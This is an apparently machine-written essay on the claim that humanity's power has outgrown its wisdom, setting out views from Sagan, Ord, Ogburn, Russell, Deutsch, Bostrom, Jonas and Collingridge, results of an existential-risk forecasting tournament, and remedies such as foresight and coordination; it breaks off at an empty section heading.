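# Power Outpacing Wisdom as an Explanation of Human-Made Existential Risk

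## The claim that humanity's power has outgrown its wisdom

A common explanation of why humans endanger their own survival is that their power has grown faster than their wisdom. The astronomer Carl Sagan gave the claim its best-known wording in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994). He wrote that many of the dangers come from science and technology, but the deeper reason is that "we have become powerful without becoming commensurately wise." The philosopher Toby Ord quotes that line in *The Precipice* (2020) and builds his own case around it. He writes that humanity can now destroy itself, while its wisdom "has grown only falteringly, if at all, and lags dangerously behind." He also quotes Barack Obama, who said as president that the scientific revolution that split the atom "requires a moral revolution as well."

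According to this claim, humanity runs a high risk of destroying itself because it has too little wisdom for the power it holds. This explanation suggests a remedy, but only a vague one, because "wisdom" covers many things. It includes knowing what a new weapon would do, as well as the ability of rival governments to keep an agreement about that weapon. A civilisation could easily have the knowledge without the ability.

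### Existential risk and the time of perils

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. Ord counts an unrecoverable worldwide collapse of civilisation and an inescapable dystopia as such losses, but not a new dark age that ends after some centuries, however terrible. Anthropogenic risk arises from human action, and his examples are nuclear war, climate change, engineered pathogens and AI systems more capable than the people who try to control them. Natural risk comes from asteroids and other disasters that humans don't cause.

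Ord holds that the anthropogenic risks now outstrip all the natural ones combined. Some arithmetic shows why the natural ones have to be small. *Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old, or 2,000 centuries. If nature had carried a 1 in 100 chance of extinction in every one of those centuries, the species would have had about two chances in a billion of lasting until now. At 1 in 1,000 per century it would have had about a 14 per cent chance. So a natural risk much above 1 in 1,000 per century is hard to square with the record. (Only survivors can do this sum, which weakens it somewhat. But a typical mammalian species lasts around a million years, and that corresponds to a risk nearer 1 in 10,000 per century.)

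Ord contrasted this with his own 2020 estimate of the existential risk in the present century, which was around 1 in 6. His best guess for the twentieth century was 1 in 100. These figures are much less well supported than the one for natural risk, because nobody can count how often civilisations like this one destroy themselves. The 1 in 6 is one careful person's judgement, and he says it cannot be precise and is open to revision. Even if he overstated the danger tenfold, the remaining 1 in 60 would still be more than fifteen times as high as a natural risk of 1 in 1,000.

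In *Pale Blue Dot*, Sagan calls the period in which such a risk prevails "the time of perils." He imagines that on many planets life evolves, intelligence follows, and a species discovers the laws of nature and quickly builds devices that can alter its world. Some civilisations limit what their members may do and survive this period. Others, "not so lucky or so prudent, perish." The time of perils is thus a limited period of high risk that a civilisation must get through to become safe. Ord calls humanity's own passage through it the Precipice and dates its start to the first atomic explosion.

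He expects the time of perils to last a few centuries at most, because humanity will either reduce the risk or suffer a catastrophe. At a constant risk of 1 in 6 per century, the chance of surviving four centuries is a little under one half, and the chance of surviving ten is about 16 per cent. The hopeful outcome requires a low post-peril risk, meaning the risk per century that remains once the time of perils is over. If that risk stayed at 1 in 6, there would be no safer period to reach.

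### Three claims in one

The diagnosis joins three claims, and a person can accept one of them and doubt the next.

One part of the claim, which needs little defence, is that humanity's power has grown fast. Power here means the ability to change the world on a large scale, including the ability to destroy. Ord traces its growth through the Agricultural, Scientific and Industrial Revolutions to the atomic bomb. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima did as much damage as thousands of conventional bombs, and soon a single thermonuclear bomb held more energy than all the explosives used in the Second World War.

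The claim that wisdom has grown slowly, or not at all, needs much more support. Ord's opening chapter includes possible evidence against it. Before the Industrial Revolution one person in ten could read and write, and now more than eight in ten can. Women, children, the poor, foreigners and minorities have won recognition that earlier societies refused them, and people are less accepting of violence. Whether these changes count as growth in wisdom depends on how wisdom is defined.

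The claim that wisdom lags behind power is also ambiguous, since it can mean that wisdom has hardly grown or that it has grown less than humanity now needs. Sagan writes that the powers technology has delivered "now require a degree of consideration and foresight" that nobody needed before. In this version, wisdom may have grown a great deal and still fall short, because the need for it has grown too. A band of foragers with hand axes could not endanger the species, however foolish they were. A critic who shows that people have become wiser therefore answers Ord's "falteringly, if at all", but not Sagan's version.

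The remaining claim is that the gap between power and wisdom causes the risk. If so, the same technology would be much less dangerous in wiser hands. Ord accepts this. He writes that the problem is "not so much an excess of technology as a lack of wisdom", and he denies that he is arguing against technology, since without it humanity would eventually fall to some natural disaster. He is optimistic because human action creates the greatest risks and can therefore remove them.

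The inference shows that different choices would remove the risk, but not that wiser people would make those choices. Two governments may both understand what a nuclear war would do and want to avoid one, yet still build missiles because each fears how the other will use its own. One can call that a failure of wisdom, but then "wisdom" covers the governments' situation as well as the qualities of the people who run them.

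### What Sagan and Ord mean by wisdom

Neither Sagan nor Ord defines wisdom, and the qualities they list overlap only in foresight. Sagan asks for "consideration and foresight." He later warns that humanity will almost certainly have no future if it becomes even slightly more "violent, shortsighted, ignorant, and selfish" than it is. Shortsightedness and ignorance are failures to look ahead or to know, but violence and selfishness are faults of motive, and a selfish person may have excellent foresight. Ord writes that humanity lacks "the maturity, coordination and foresight" to avoid mistakes from which it could never recover.

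Sagan's other passages widen the range again. The civilisations that survive in his story do so by placing limits on what may be done, which sounds more like law than insight. He expects that any humans who reach the stars "will have changed our institutions and ourselves", and he calls this a matter of natural selection, because the reckless will not survive to make the trip. This is a prediction about survivors and gives no reason to think that humanity will be among them. In *Billions and Billions* (1997), his last book, he wonders whether people are grown-up enough for the products of science, and asks whether it would be wise to give a handgun to an infant, a toddler or a teenager. He then supposes that decades pass after the shot before anyone notices that it has hit somebody. That delay would be a problem even for responsible adults, who have the maturity the child lacks but still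 could not see what they had done.

Ord also compares humanity to a person growing up. If a species lives for a million years and a person for eighty, humanity is sixteen, just old enough to get into serious trouble. But the dangers he describes do not all resemble a teenager's mistakes. He contrasts nuclear weapons, which a handful of powerful actors control, with climate change, which adds up from the small effects of everybody's choices. He opens the book with the Soviet submarine B-59, whose captain ordered his crew to ready a nuclear torpedo in October 1962. That captain, sweltering and cut off from Moscow, had little in common with a general staff with a war plan or a billion motorists, and it would be surprising if they all lacked the same thing.

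Four readings of "wisdom" come out of these texts, each with its own remedy:

- Knowledge and foresight: people find out too late what their inventions can do, so they should study the dangers before the technology arrives.
- Coordination: states and companies may see the danger and still be unable to act on it together, which calls for treaties and for institutions that can hold the parties to them. The physicist Max Tegmark's phrase for the contest between technology and its management, the "wisdom race", belongs largely here.
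- Good motives: people care too little about strangers and descendants, or are too ready to fight. Some philosophers propose moral enhancement, which means improving people's motives by education, drugs or biological change.
- A virtue of humanity as a whole: the species, taken as a single agent, lacks the prudence and patience that Ord lists among the "civilisational virtues", and would have to build them up through its culture and institutions over generations.

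The choice between them affects which remedy would work. Even an excellent forecast of a nuclear winter would not help two governments that already fear one and distrust each other, and a treaty cannot protect against a danger that nobody has noticed.

### Earlier versions, 1922 to 1955

The idea that society lags behind its technology predates the atomic bomb. The American sociologist William Ogburn called it cultural lag in *Social Change with Respect to Culture and Original Nature* (1922). He separated material culture (houses, factories, machines) from the "adaptive culture" of customs, laws and governments through which people adjust to material conditions. Inventions change material culture first, and adaptive culture follows, sometimes decades later. In one of his examples, clearing American forests made sense while trees were plentiful and settlers few. By about 1875 the growth of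 population and industry called for conservation, but no large conservation movement began until about 1904, so Ogburn put the lag at a quarter of a century or more. He gave ordinary reasons for such delays. Nobody has yet thought of the needed law, or the legislature meets only every second year, or the people who suffer are not the people who would have to pay. He also noted that modern humans are biologically much the same as the cave men of the last ice age, and that they would have fewer social problems if they were less selfish and aggressive. The harm he had in mind was maladjustment or, at worst, revolution, and he did not discuss human extinction.

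Measuring a lag requires deciding when the old custom stopped fitting, and Ogburn admitted that in many cases this is "a matter of argument and opinion rather than a matter of fact." A reformer can always describe the absence of his favourite reform as a lag. Later sociologists pursued this criticism, and *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a study of the history of cultural lag as a concept, attributes its long survival to how it let social scientists take sides while appearing to measure. The study also records a brief revival of the concept when atomic power arrived. The same criticism applies to Sagan and Ord, who have no unit for wisdom either, though hardly anyone would call the outcome they are concerned with, the end of the species, a matter of taste.

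Two years after that book, Bertrand Russell gave a darker version of the idea in *Icarus or The Future of Science* (1924), a reply to the biologist J. B. S. Haldane's attractive picture of what science would do for human happiness. Russell argued that science lets the holders of power carry out their purposes more fully, and that their purposes were mostly bad. He compared people to domestic dogs, which overeat because they are well fed but still have the fierce hunger that wolves need when food is hard to get. Humans have also kept their instincts of rivalry, and because science has made these far easier to indulge, the danger for humans is over-fighting. Russell thought intelligence would be enough if people were rational, but that passion leads them to believe it is in their interest to injure others.

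Russell also considered, half as a joke, improving people's motives directly. If kindness depends on the glands, a secret society of physiologists could kidnap all the world's rulers on a given day and inject them with benevolence. But the physiologists would first have to inject themselves, since otherwise they would rather win titles by injecting ferocity into army recruits. People who are not already kind will not use the means of making people kind, which is a serious objection to any plan for improving motives. Although Russell thought bad motives were the problem, this objection left him with only a political remedy, a world government. He thought it would come about only by force and would be cruel at first, perhaps under the domination of the United States. He ended by wondering whether the collapse of civilisation might be preferable.

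Russell returned to the subject after the hydrogen bomb was developed. The National WWII Museum's *Standing against "Universal Death"* credits him with the text of *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto*, which he made public on 9 July 1955, a few months after Einstein's death. Eleven scientists and thinkers signed it, including Russell and Einstein. The stakes were now the same as in Ord's book. The signatories reported that a bomb 2,500 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima was possible, and that a war with many such bombs might end the human race by spreading radioactive dust. They asked people to "learn to think in a new way."

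The meaning of the new thinking shifts from paragraph to paragraph. At one point it is knowledge, since the public still imagines the loss of a few cities and the experts who know most are the gloomiest. At another it is imagination, because "mankind" feels too abstract for people to grasp that they and their grandchildren are in danger. In the closing appeal, the obstacle is quarrels that people cannot forget. The most careful argument in the text is separate from these and concerns a ban on hydrogen bombs. The signatories thought a ban would calm fears in peacetime but would not survive the outbreak of war, since both sides would start building bombs at once and a side that held back would lose. That reasoning holds even for well-informed and well-meaning governments. The signatories therefore demanded that states give up war itself and accept limits on their sovereignty.

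### The claim in 2026

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has since applied the claim to his own industry. Axios, in *Behind the Curtain* (2026), covered his 38-page essay on 26 January 2026, the day it came out. *The Adolescence of Technology* opens with a scene from the film of Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which a panel asks an astronomer who hopes to represent humanity what single question she would put to an alien civilisation. She would ask how the aliens survived their "technological adolescence" without destroying themselves. Amodei wishes he had the answer. He writes that AI is about to give humanity almost unimaginable power, and that it is deeply unclear whether "our social, political, and technological systems possess the maturity to ..."

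Near the end he retells Sagan's story of the many planets, with AI as the last and hardest test after industrialisation and nuclear weapons. He writes that whether humanity passes will depend on "our character and our determination as a species", so the maturity required is now that of humanity itself rather than of its systems. Yet a page earlier he describes a different kind of obstacle, which he calls a trap. AI promises so much money and military advantage that civilisation can hardly restrain it. If one company stops, others build the same thing nearly as fast, and if all the companies in democracies stop, the autocracies carry on. He concludes that stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, is untenable, and that the most anyone can do is deny the autocracies advanced chips for a few years and use that time to build more carefully.

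Amodei runs one of the companies in the race, and the conclusion that nobody can stop it suits such a company. That is a reason to check his argument, but it does not refute it, since the signatories of 1955 reasoned about hydrogen bombs in much the same way and had no commercial interest in doing so. The conclusion does fit awkwardly with his appeal to character, because the trap he describes would also hold people of excellent character unless enough of them were prepared to fall behind a rival on principle. Amodei does ask for something of the sort when he writes that there will be "a time for courage", but he means the courage of people who risk their own livelihoods and safety, and he does not explain how it would restrain a competitor who has none.

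## Wisdom as knowledge and foresight

On one reading of the diagnosis, people lack wisdom when they don't know what their technology can do. Humanity has often lacked this knowledge. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union built up nuclear arsenals for more than thirty years before scientists worked out, in the early 1980s, that smoke from burning cities might darken the sky and ruin harvests around the world.

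On another reading, people lack foresight. They could find the facts or at least estimate them, but they don't look for them or weigh them before acting. The physicist Richard Feynman accused himself of something like this, in a story that Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) retells. Feynman thought he had been right to join the atomic bomb project, since Hitler might have got the bomb first. But he carried on after it became clear that Hitler had failed to get one and that the Allies could defeat Germany without it, and he later thought that his moral failure lay in not reconsidering. He already had the facts he needed, so more research would not have helped.

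### Sagan on public ignorance of science

Sagan made his fullest case for knowledge in *The Demon-Haunted World* (1995). He writes that modern societies depend on science and technology for their food, medicine, transport and defence, but almost nobody understands either. He calls this a "combustible mixture of ignorance and power" and expects it to lead to disaster sooner or later. He cites surveys in which 63 per cent of American adults did not know that the last dinosaur died before the first human arose.

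Ignorance about dinosaurs is harmless in itself, but Sagan worries that in a democracy the same people have to decide, through their votes, about nuclear weapons and the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Voters who cannot follow the argument must either leave the decision to specialists, who may have interests of their own, or believe whoever sounds most confident. He therefore wants schools and broadcasters to teach the method of science as well as its results, so that people ask for independent confirmation, consider several explanations, and distrust the one they happen to like. He also describes science as an early warning system for the dangers that technology creates, though such a system is of little use if people can't tell real warnings from false alarms.

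Public education would help most where the public has a say and specialists have already found the danger. It would have done less about the hydrogen bomb, which governments developed in secret with the help of some of the best physicists alive. Sagan knew this, and a chapter of the same book concerns Edward Teller, a physicist who understood the science, pressed for the hydrogen bomb, and later opposed bans on nuclear tests. Sagan hopes that citizens who understood more science would watch such people more closely. This is plausible, but he has no evidence that a better-taught public would have stopped Teller.

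### Deutsch's thesis that all evils come from ignorance

The physicist David Deutsch goes much further than Sagan. In *The Principle of Optimism*, part of his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that all evils come from insufficient knowledge. He means this first to explain failure. When people try to improve something and fail, he writes, it is "always because we did not know enough, in time."

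Deutsch argues that the laws of nature either forbid or permit any change people might want to make in the world, and that only ignorance of how to make a permitted change can make it technologically impossible. For example, a sick person is a physical object, and no law of physics forbids turning that object into the same person in good health, so a cure exists and people only have to find it. He makes an exception for brain damage that has destroyed the patient's personality. Resources can run short, but Deutsch defines wealth as the range of physical changes that one can cause, and people extend that range by learning.

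Deutsch also applies the thesis to war. When the science writer John Horgan asked him in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch* whether world peace was possible, he said yes, reasoning that war is an evil, that all evils are due to lack of knowledge, and that only the laws of physics limit what people can learn. This argument relies on his counting moral knowledge as knowledge. He holds that morality, like physics, has truths, and that people make progress towards them by criticising their explanations. On this view, a tyrant who starts a war is ignorant of something, even if he knows exactly what his weapons will do.

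If "knowledge" is defined this broadly, the thesis is no longer an alternative to the other readings of wisdom. Bad motives count as a lack of moral knowledge, and governments' failure to cooperate counts as a lack of knowledge about institutions. That may be true, but it doesn't help anyone choose a remedy. A foundation trying to reduce existential risk would still have to decide whether to fund climate models or peace negotiations. Sagan's narrower claim at least gives it a reason to fund science teaching.

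The words "in time" also matter. Deutsch tells the story of a condemned prisoner who is reprieved after promising to teach the king's horse to talk within a year. The prisoner reasons that a lot can happen in a year, since the king might die or the horse might talk. Deutsch admires him for leaving room for solutions that nobody can yet imagine. But the prisoner has that room only because the king agreed to wait, and Deutsch accepts that humanity has no such promise. In *Surviving the Cosmos* (Harris, 2016), he says that the survival of civilisation and of the species is not guaranteed, and that the only guarantee is that people *can* survive. Even if a solution exists, the risk that nobody finds it soon enough may be very high.

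### Knowledge as a source of power

The argument from physics also applies to destruction. If the laws of nature permit a device that would kill everybody, only ignorance makes it technologically impossible. Deutsch's definition of wealth would work almost as well as a definition of power, so increasing knowledge to help wisdom catch up with power may also increase power.

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable somebody to cause it. Some of these hazards come from detailed data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, and others from an idea alone. The idea that a fission reaction could make a bomb may be all a capable team needs, and once one country has exploded such a bomb, every other country knows that it can be done. Even public facts can become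 more dangerous when somebody draws attention to them. An attacker must search countless ways of doing harm for the best one, and a public debate about the weakest point in a country's defences shortens that search.

Bostrom's concept of a development hazard is closest to the diagnosis. Progress in a field gives people new capabilities, and some of these have bad consequences even if no particular enemy is waiting to use them. The physicists who studied quantum theory and particles before the Second World War worked mostly for the pleasure of discovery, and their results laid the foundation for the atomic bomb. Bostrom thinks biology may now be in a similar position. The genomes of smallpox, Ebola and the Spanish flu virus are public, and machines that make DNA are getting better and easier to obtain. Much of the same research leads to vaccines and treatments, so nobody can simply keep the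 protective knowledge and discard the dangerous knowledge.

Research can even be self-defeating for the country that is ahead. Suppose a leading military power's secrets leak once it is about one generation of weapons ahead of its rivals. If it invents the next generation sooner, its lead stays the same, and both sides get more destructive weapons earlier. Bostrom suggests that a country already far superior in conventional weapons might have done better not to rush to develop the fission bomb.

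Bostrom writes that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to carry on as if it did not exist, because the benefits of information are so large and ignorance is often more dangerous. Trying to suppress information can also make matters worse. An adversary who notices that someone is hiding an idea may infer that it is valuable, and officials whose status depends on secrets have a personal reason to want more of them. Bostrom ends by calling it "an open question whether more knowledge is safer."

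### Whether protective knowledge can stay ahead

Deutsch recognizes that knowledge can be dangerous, and he told Horgan that his greatest worry was weapons of mass destruction in the hands of people with evil ideologies. But he argues that the defenders can learn faster. A society with what he calls traditions of criticism lets people question any idea and replace the bad ones, so it finds and corrects its mistakes. A tyranny or a fanatical sect protects its central ideas from criticism, so it ought to discover less.

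Deutsch applied this to nuclear weapons in a dialogue with the psychologist Steven Pinker, which Joseph Walker published as *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*. Pinker wondered whether the atomic bomb was inevitable. He suggested that without the war against the Nazis, perhaps no country would have paid for the Manhattan Project, and people might have had microchips and vaccines but no weapons of mass destruction. Deutsch doubted this because physicists already knew how much energy uranium holds. He thought that by 2023 the secret would have got out and states such as North Korea would have had the bomb. He prefers a world in which "the good guys" have it first, because their weapons deter attacks and give them decades to suppress the bad actors.

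This argument for an early discovery also implies that the advantage is temporary. Deutsch said that a nuclear weapon now costs a much smaller share of a country's wealth than in 1944, and that the share will keep falling. He thinks people must eventually spread Enlightenment values to the bad actors, and that "otherwise we're doomed." His hopes therefore depend on people's values changing within a limited time, which physics and engineering can at best extend.

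Whether defenders can use the time depends partly on what nature makes possible. Vaccination let doctors eradicate smallpox, but nobody has a comparable defence against a large attack with nuclear missiles. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* considers the possibility that at some level of technology civilisation almost certainly gets devastated, for instance because anybody with basic training in biology can kill millions. It also asks readers to imagine that physics had turned out differently and that anyone could release nuclear energy with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Open societies in such a world would still have had better science than their enemies, but it is hard to see how that would have saved their cities. Attackers there would need to succeed only a few times, so learning faster would help only if a defence existed and could be deployed quickly.

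Bostrom cannot show that such a technology lies ahead, nor can Deutsch rule it out. The astrophysicist Martin Rees, who debated Deutsch in 2015, takes a more mixed view. In organism.earth's summary, *Optimism, Knowledge, and the Future of Enlightenment* (2015), he comes across as an optimist about technology and a pessimist about politics. If he is right, people may well discover the protective knowledge and then fail to use it.

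### Jonas on acting beyond one's power to predict

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979, in English 1984), the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas built an ethics around people's lack of foresight. He argues that for most of history, the effects of human actions were close in place and time. A decent person could judge those actions with ordinary good sense, and no one blamed him for what happened centuries later. Modern technology changes the whole planet, and its effects add up and are sometimes irreversible. Jonas argues that people who act on this scale have a duty to know the consequences on the same scale. He thinks nobody can fully meet this duty, because the power to act grows faster than the power to predict, so he makes recognising one's ignorance part of ethics too.

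Deutsch offers a reason why this gap should persist. In his dialogue with Pinker, he imagined asking someone in 1900 what knowledge would be needed to produce plenty of electricity in 2000. Nobody would have mentioned the uranium atom. People cannot predict a discovery without already having made it, so they cannot list the dangers that depend on it either. Once the relevant knowledge exists, however, people who look for the danger can sometimes see it early. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom notes that the example of Leo Szilard suggests that much of the physicists' naivety about their work was avoidable at least as early as 1933, when Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction, twelve years before Hiroshima.

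Since people must act before they know the outcome, Jonas proposes a rule for when serious forecasts disagree about a technology that could affect humanity's survival. People should give the bad forecast priority over the good one. One reason is that evolution works in small steps, so its mistakes can be survived, whereas technology makes large changes that leave less time to correct mistakes. Technologies also gather momentum, so people are freer to choose at the first step than later. His main reason is moral. People may gamble with what is their own, but the existence of humanity belongs to everybody, including people not yet born, so no one may gamble with it. Jonas would therefore refuse a technology with a 99 per cent chance of making life splendid and a 1 per cent chance of ending it.

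The difficulty is that somebody can usually forecast a bad outcome for the alternative too. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch argues that nobody can be sure present knowledge and wealth are enough to deal with the next unforeseen disaster. A truly cautious civilisation would then have to keep innovating, because that has served people best in the past.

Jonas has a partial answer. He allows risking everything to avert the worst evil, but not to obtain a greater good, so his rule doesn't forbid a technology that is the only protection against extinction. He thinks most technological projects aim at improvement rather than rescue. Delay is also easier to justify than Deutsch suggests. If the natural extinction risk is 1 in 10,000 per century, and the technology protects only against natural threats, waiting a hundred years for it adds about that much risk. The delay is worthwhile if it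 lowers the technology's own chance of ending humanity by more than that. Deutsch's argument is strong against a permanent halt but much weaker against a pause.

Deutsch also limits his own argument for innovation. He writes that an innovation can do only finite harm, while its benefits can be unlimited, unless it destroys the growth of knowledge itself. Human extinction would end that growth, so his general case for taking chances does not cover the kind of risk that worries Jonas.

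### The Collingridge dilemma and the limits of trial and error

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a practical difficulty with foresight in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows its effects well enough to say what should change. By the time the effects are plain, factories, jobs, laws and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is a British Royal Commission that studied the motor car early in the twentieth century and thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads. The commissioners could observe the dust, but they could hardly have been confident about how the car would later reshape cities.

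Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that are easy to correct and keeping alternatives open, so that a society can recover from its mistakes. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. By his standard, several small power stations are safer than one enormous project that takes fifteen years to build. Pinker takes a similar view, though he is less worried. In Walker's dialogue, he expected the real safety problems of artificial intelligence to become apparent as engineers build particular systems, and thought that many of the harms from these systems "probably can't be anticipated until they're actually built."

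Trial and error is sensible for most technologies, and it made steam engines and aeroplanes safer. When boilers burst, engineers found out why and built better ones. Deutsch likewise told Horgan that progress comes only through "piecemeal, tentative improvements." But the method works only if somebody survives the mistake and can correct it. Bostrom concluded in an earlier paper, *Existential Risks* (2002), that humanity cannot handle existential risks this way, because the error leaves no opportunity to learn. It must act on threats that have never happened and pay for protection against events that may never come.

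A long run of successes does not remove the problem. If humanity introduced 500 technologies, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending the species, it would have about a 61 per cent chance of surviving them all, and the survivors would look back on a perfect safety record. In *Billions and Billions*, Sagan discusses an everyday form of the mistake of treating past survival as proof of safety. The argument is that every generation thinks its problems may be fatal and every generation has survived, so people who warn of catastrophe are Chicken Littles. Sagan grants that this argument was a useful check on hysteria, but thinks it has lost much of its force now that people can alter the whole planet.

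People can still learn something about final errors from experience, because some of these errors resemble smaller accidents or near misses. A laboratory leak that infects three people shows how one might infect millions, and an incident in which a submarine commander almost fires a nuclear torpedo shows what is wrong with the chain of command. But near misses are ambiguous, and an admiral can read the same incident as proof that the safeguards held. With a new kind of technology, smaller accidents may not happen at all, or may happen only shortly before the large one.

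### A test of foresight

If people cannot rely on trial and error to deal with these risks, they need some way to estimate them beforehand. Deutsch thinks that attaching a probability to the end of civilisation is a mistake. He told Pinker that such a number describes what somebody believes, whereas the event depends on vast numbers of unknown future forces. He also thinks that using such numbers gives alarmists an unfair advantage in arguments. If a sceptic concedes even one chance in a million, the alarmist replies that this is far too high a risk of human extinction and that everyone must now do as he says.

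That complaint holds against people who treat the loss as infinite. If the loss is finite, the estimated probability limits what an alarmist can reasonably demand. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people now alive amounts to 8,000 deaths on average, which justifies some effort but not unlimited effort. (Counting future generations would raise the figure a great deal, but how much to count them is a separate dispute.) Pinker defended numerical estimates on other grounds, citing the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that people who put numbers on their expectations and adjust them as news comes in regularly predict better than pundits with grand theories. Pinker conceded that the figures may be little better than random where ignorance is "spectacular".

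Tetlock and his colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute then applied the method to existential risk. Their Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 169 participants. Some were experts on subjects such as nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and artificial intelligence. Others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages. Participants forecast alone, then discussed the questions within their own group, then worked in teams that mixed experts and superforecasters, and finally considered another team's reasoning. They earned rewards for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

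The organisers could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, so for the distant questions they rewarded participants for accurately predicting what the other participants would say. This gives people a reason to listen to the other side, but it doesn't show whether either side is correct, because a whole group can share a mistake.

*The Extinction Tournament*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill did not combine into the single good estimate that had been hoped for. Months of argument, with money at stake, barely moved either group. At the end, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 per cent. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 20 and 9 per cent. The groups were furthest apart on some of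 the newest dangers. Experts gave a 3 per cent chance of extinction from artificial intelligence, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent.

Careful people with access to the same arguments can thus differ sixfold in their estimates of the risk that humanity goes extinct this century. This is a poor result for anyone who hoped that foresight could supply a reliable number. Even the lower median, however, supports the case for governments to take the danger seriously, since it is about ten times the upper limit on natural risk of 1 in 1,000 per century. Both medians are well below Ord's 1 in 6, though his figure also covers collapses and tyrannies that leave people alive.

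By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions about the near future had answers, so the institute could score the forecasts. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the experts and the superforecasters did about equally well overall. If one group had clearly done better, that would have been a reason, though not a very strong one, to trust its forecasts for 2100 too. Because neither did, the results don't help settle the long-range disagreement.

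Both groups also made a mistake in the same direction. They had estimated how well language models would do on three tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). The models scored much higher than the forecasters expected, as the institute reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

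| Test | Experts' probability of the result that occurred | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |

A single event forecast at 9 per cent proves little, since such events should happen about one time in eleven. Three surprises together are stronger evidence. If the tests were independent, the chance of all three results would be roughly 1 in 740 on the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 43 on the experts'. These odds exaggerate the failure, because general progress in language models raises all three scores. Even so, both groups had thought each result less likely than not. They underestimated how fast a powerful technology would advance over less than three years, which is the kind of error Jonas would expect. The experts, who were also the more worried group, came closer on these questions, but three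 tests in one field are weak evidence about who is right about extinction.

### Research, assessment and precaution

If the problem is a lack of knowledge, the remedy is more research into the effects of technology, along with education so that people can use the results. Given Bostrom's argument, this can't mean more research of every kind. Studying how smoke behaves in the upper atmosphere helps governments understand what a nuclear war would do without helping them fight one, whereas studying how to make a virus more infectious helps them understand pandemics but also shows how to start one. Bostrom raises the possibility that outsiders should have a say in which fields to promote, since scholars are biased in favour of their own. He also notes the danger that any exception to free inquiry will lead to more, and he leaves the question open.

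Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, proposes a more ambitious project, a map of possible technologies, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, that would locate the dangerous ones in advance. Such a map would ease Collingridge's dilemma by revealing dangers while change is still easy. It would be blank wherever a technology depends on a discovery that nobody has made. The filled areas would be an information hazard, so whoever drew the map would have to decide who may see it.

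The remedies for a lack of foresight are mostly procedures that make people consider the consequences before they act, such as forecasting tournaments and the older practice of impact assessment. Since 1970, American federal agencies have had to study the environmental effects of their major projects and publish the findings before going ahead. In 1972 Congress also set up an Office of Technology Assessment to advise it on the consequences of new technologies. The office produced about 750 reports before Congress stopped funding it in 1995. Its closure fits the foresight reading rather well, because legislators had a source of warnings and decided to do without it. Assessments also don't oblige anyone to act on the findings, so an agency can fully describe the damage a dam would do and still build it.

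Precaution goes further, because it guides decisions while the evidence is still uncertain. Its advocates and critics often have different rules in mind. Deutsch describes the precautionary principle as "avoiding everything not known to be safe", which would have ruled out fire. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992, is much milder. It says that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. Jonas's rule is stricter than Rio's but applies to fewer cases, since he would forbid only gambles with humanity's existence. Deutsch's criticism defeats the version he describes but not the Rio version, and it applies to Jonas's rule only where refusing a technology would itself endanger the species.

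Neither Pinker nor Deutsch rejects precaution in every case. When asked to name a technology whose development people should halt or slow, Pinker suggested gain-of-function research, which gives viruses new abilities such as spreading more easily. Deutsch agreed that there might be an argument for a moratorium on it under some circumstances. But he objected that not everybody would obey, and that bad actors certainly would not if the research promised them a military advantage.

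## Wisdom as coordination

A group whose members are all well informed, far-sighted and decent can still do something none of them wants if they lack a way of acting together. Tegmark (2016) comes to this view in *The Wisdom Race Is Heating Up*. He first describes wisdom as foresight, since trial and error is too dangerous with nuclear weapons or synthetic biology. He then asks why humanity did so little about climate change and came close to accidental nuclear war more than a dozen times. He answers, crediting Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, that "our incentives drove us to a bad Nash equilibrium."

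In a Nash equilibrium, no party can gain by changing only its own choice. The equilibrium is bad if all the parties would do better by changing their choices together. A fisherman who catches less mostly leaves more for the other boats, so he and the others keep fishing until the stock collapses. Tegmark sees the same pattern in deforestation and global warming. It fits the nuclear near misses less well, since several began with faulty equipment or a misread screen. But rivalry does explain why the missiles were ready to launch within minutes of a false alarm.

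Ord made a similar point in a 2020 interview for the Future of Life Institute's podcast. He said he didn't think managing the risk would be that hard if it were "a single player game", because the player could develop its power more carefully. But if one country holds off, others may run ahead and create a similar amount of risk. He counts institutions that overcome this problem as part of wisdom, since they help people think better collectively.

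Ord's comparison of humanity to a teenager points to a different fault, impatience. A teenager is a single agent and still gets into trouble, so a united humanity might also be impatient, even with no rivals to fear.

### Two states and a dangerous weapon

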